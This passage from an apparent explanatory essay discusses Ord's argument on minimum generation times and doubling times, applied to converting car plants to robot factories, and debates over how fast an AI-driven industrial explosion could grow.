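to be finite, so that infinitely many steps fit into a limited time. The improvements must also add up without limit. If no step can be shorter than some minimum, only a finite number fit in, and growth can't become infinite by any date, however large each improvement is.

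Although Ord doesn't discuss factories, the same arithmetic applies to them. Suppose the first round of conversions takes 24 months and each later round takes half as long as the one before. The rounds would take 24, 12, 6, 3 months and so on, and infinitely many would finish within 48 months. If no round can take less than four months, only four finish by then, at months 24, 36, 42 and 46. If each round doubles the number of robot plants, there are then 16 times as many as at the start, and the number doubles every four months after that.

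Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to approach zero. In AI research they range from seconds, for changes to the software around a model, to decades, for a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology. The shortest loops improve only a small part of the system and probably soon run out of useful changes. Changes to a factory take a similar range of times. A planner could rewrite a gripper's code in seconds, but a new mould takes weeks and a durability test may take months.

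A minimum generation time doesn't by itself mean slow growth. Ord distinguishes it from the doubling time, which also depends on how much each round adds:

doubling time = generation time / log₂(growth per round)

If plants took eight months to convert but each round of conversions multiplied the number of plants by eight, that number would double every 2.7 months on average. The robot industry could therefore grow quickly even if conversions were fairly slow, as long as toolmakers and suppliers could equip that many plants at once.

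Forethought expects an industrial explosion to be slower than one in AI software, partly because a complex factory takes longer to build than an AI system takes to train. Some readers called its estimates too slow. Forethought had used the breeding rates of animals such as fruit flies to suggest that the number of robots might eventually double in days or weeks. Critics objected that evolution would not necessarily have produced the fastest possible design. Others expected a superintelligence to skip large robots and develop living machines or nanotechnology, perhaps starting from a single laboratory.

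Critics also argued that a superintelligence would learn more from each robot it made. Modern engineers can build a safe rope bridge on the first attempt, whereas earlier builders might have failed many times first. The reply was that this might be a one-time gain, after which costs would fall at the usual rate. Whether the gain continues hardly matters for a single conversion, because a large one-time gain could remove most of the debugging.

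If living machines or nanotechnology proved possible, they could have a much shorter generation time than any factory. They would also make converting car plants pointless. Until someone built them, a planner would still have to work with today's machines.
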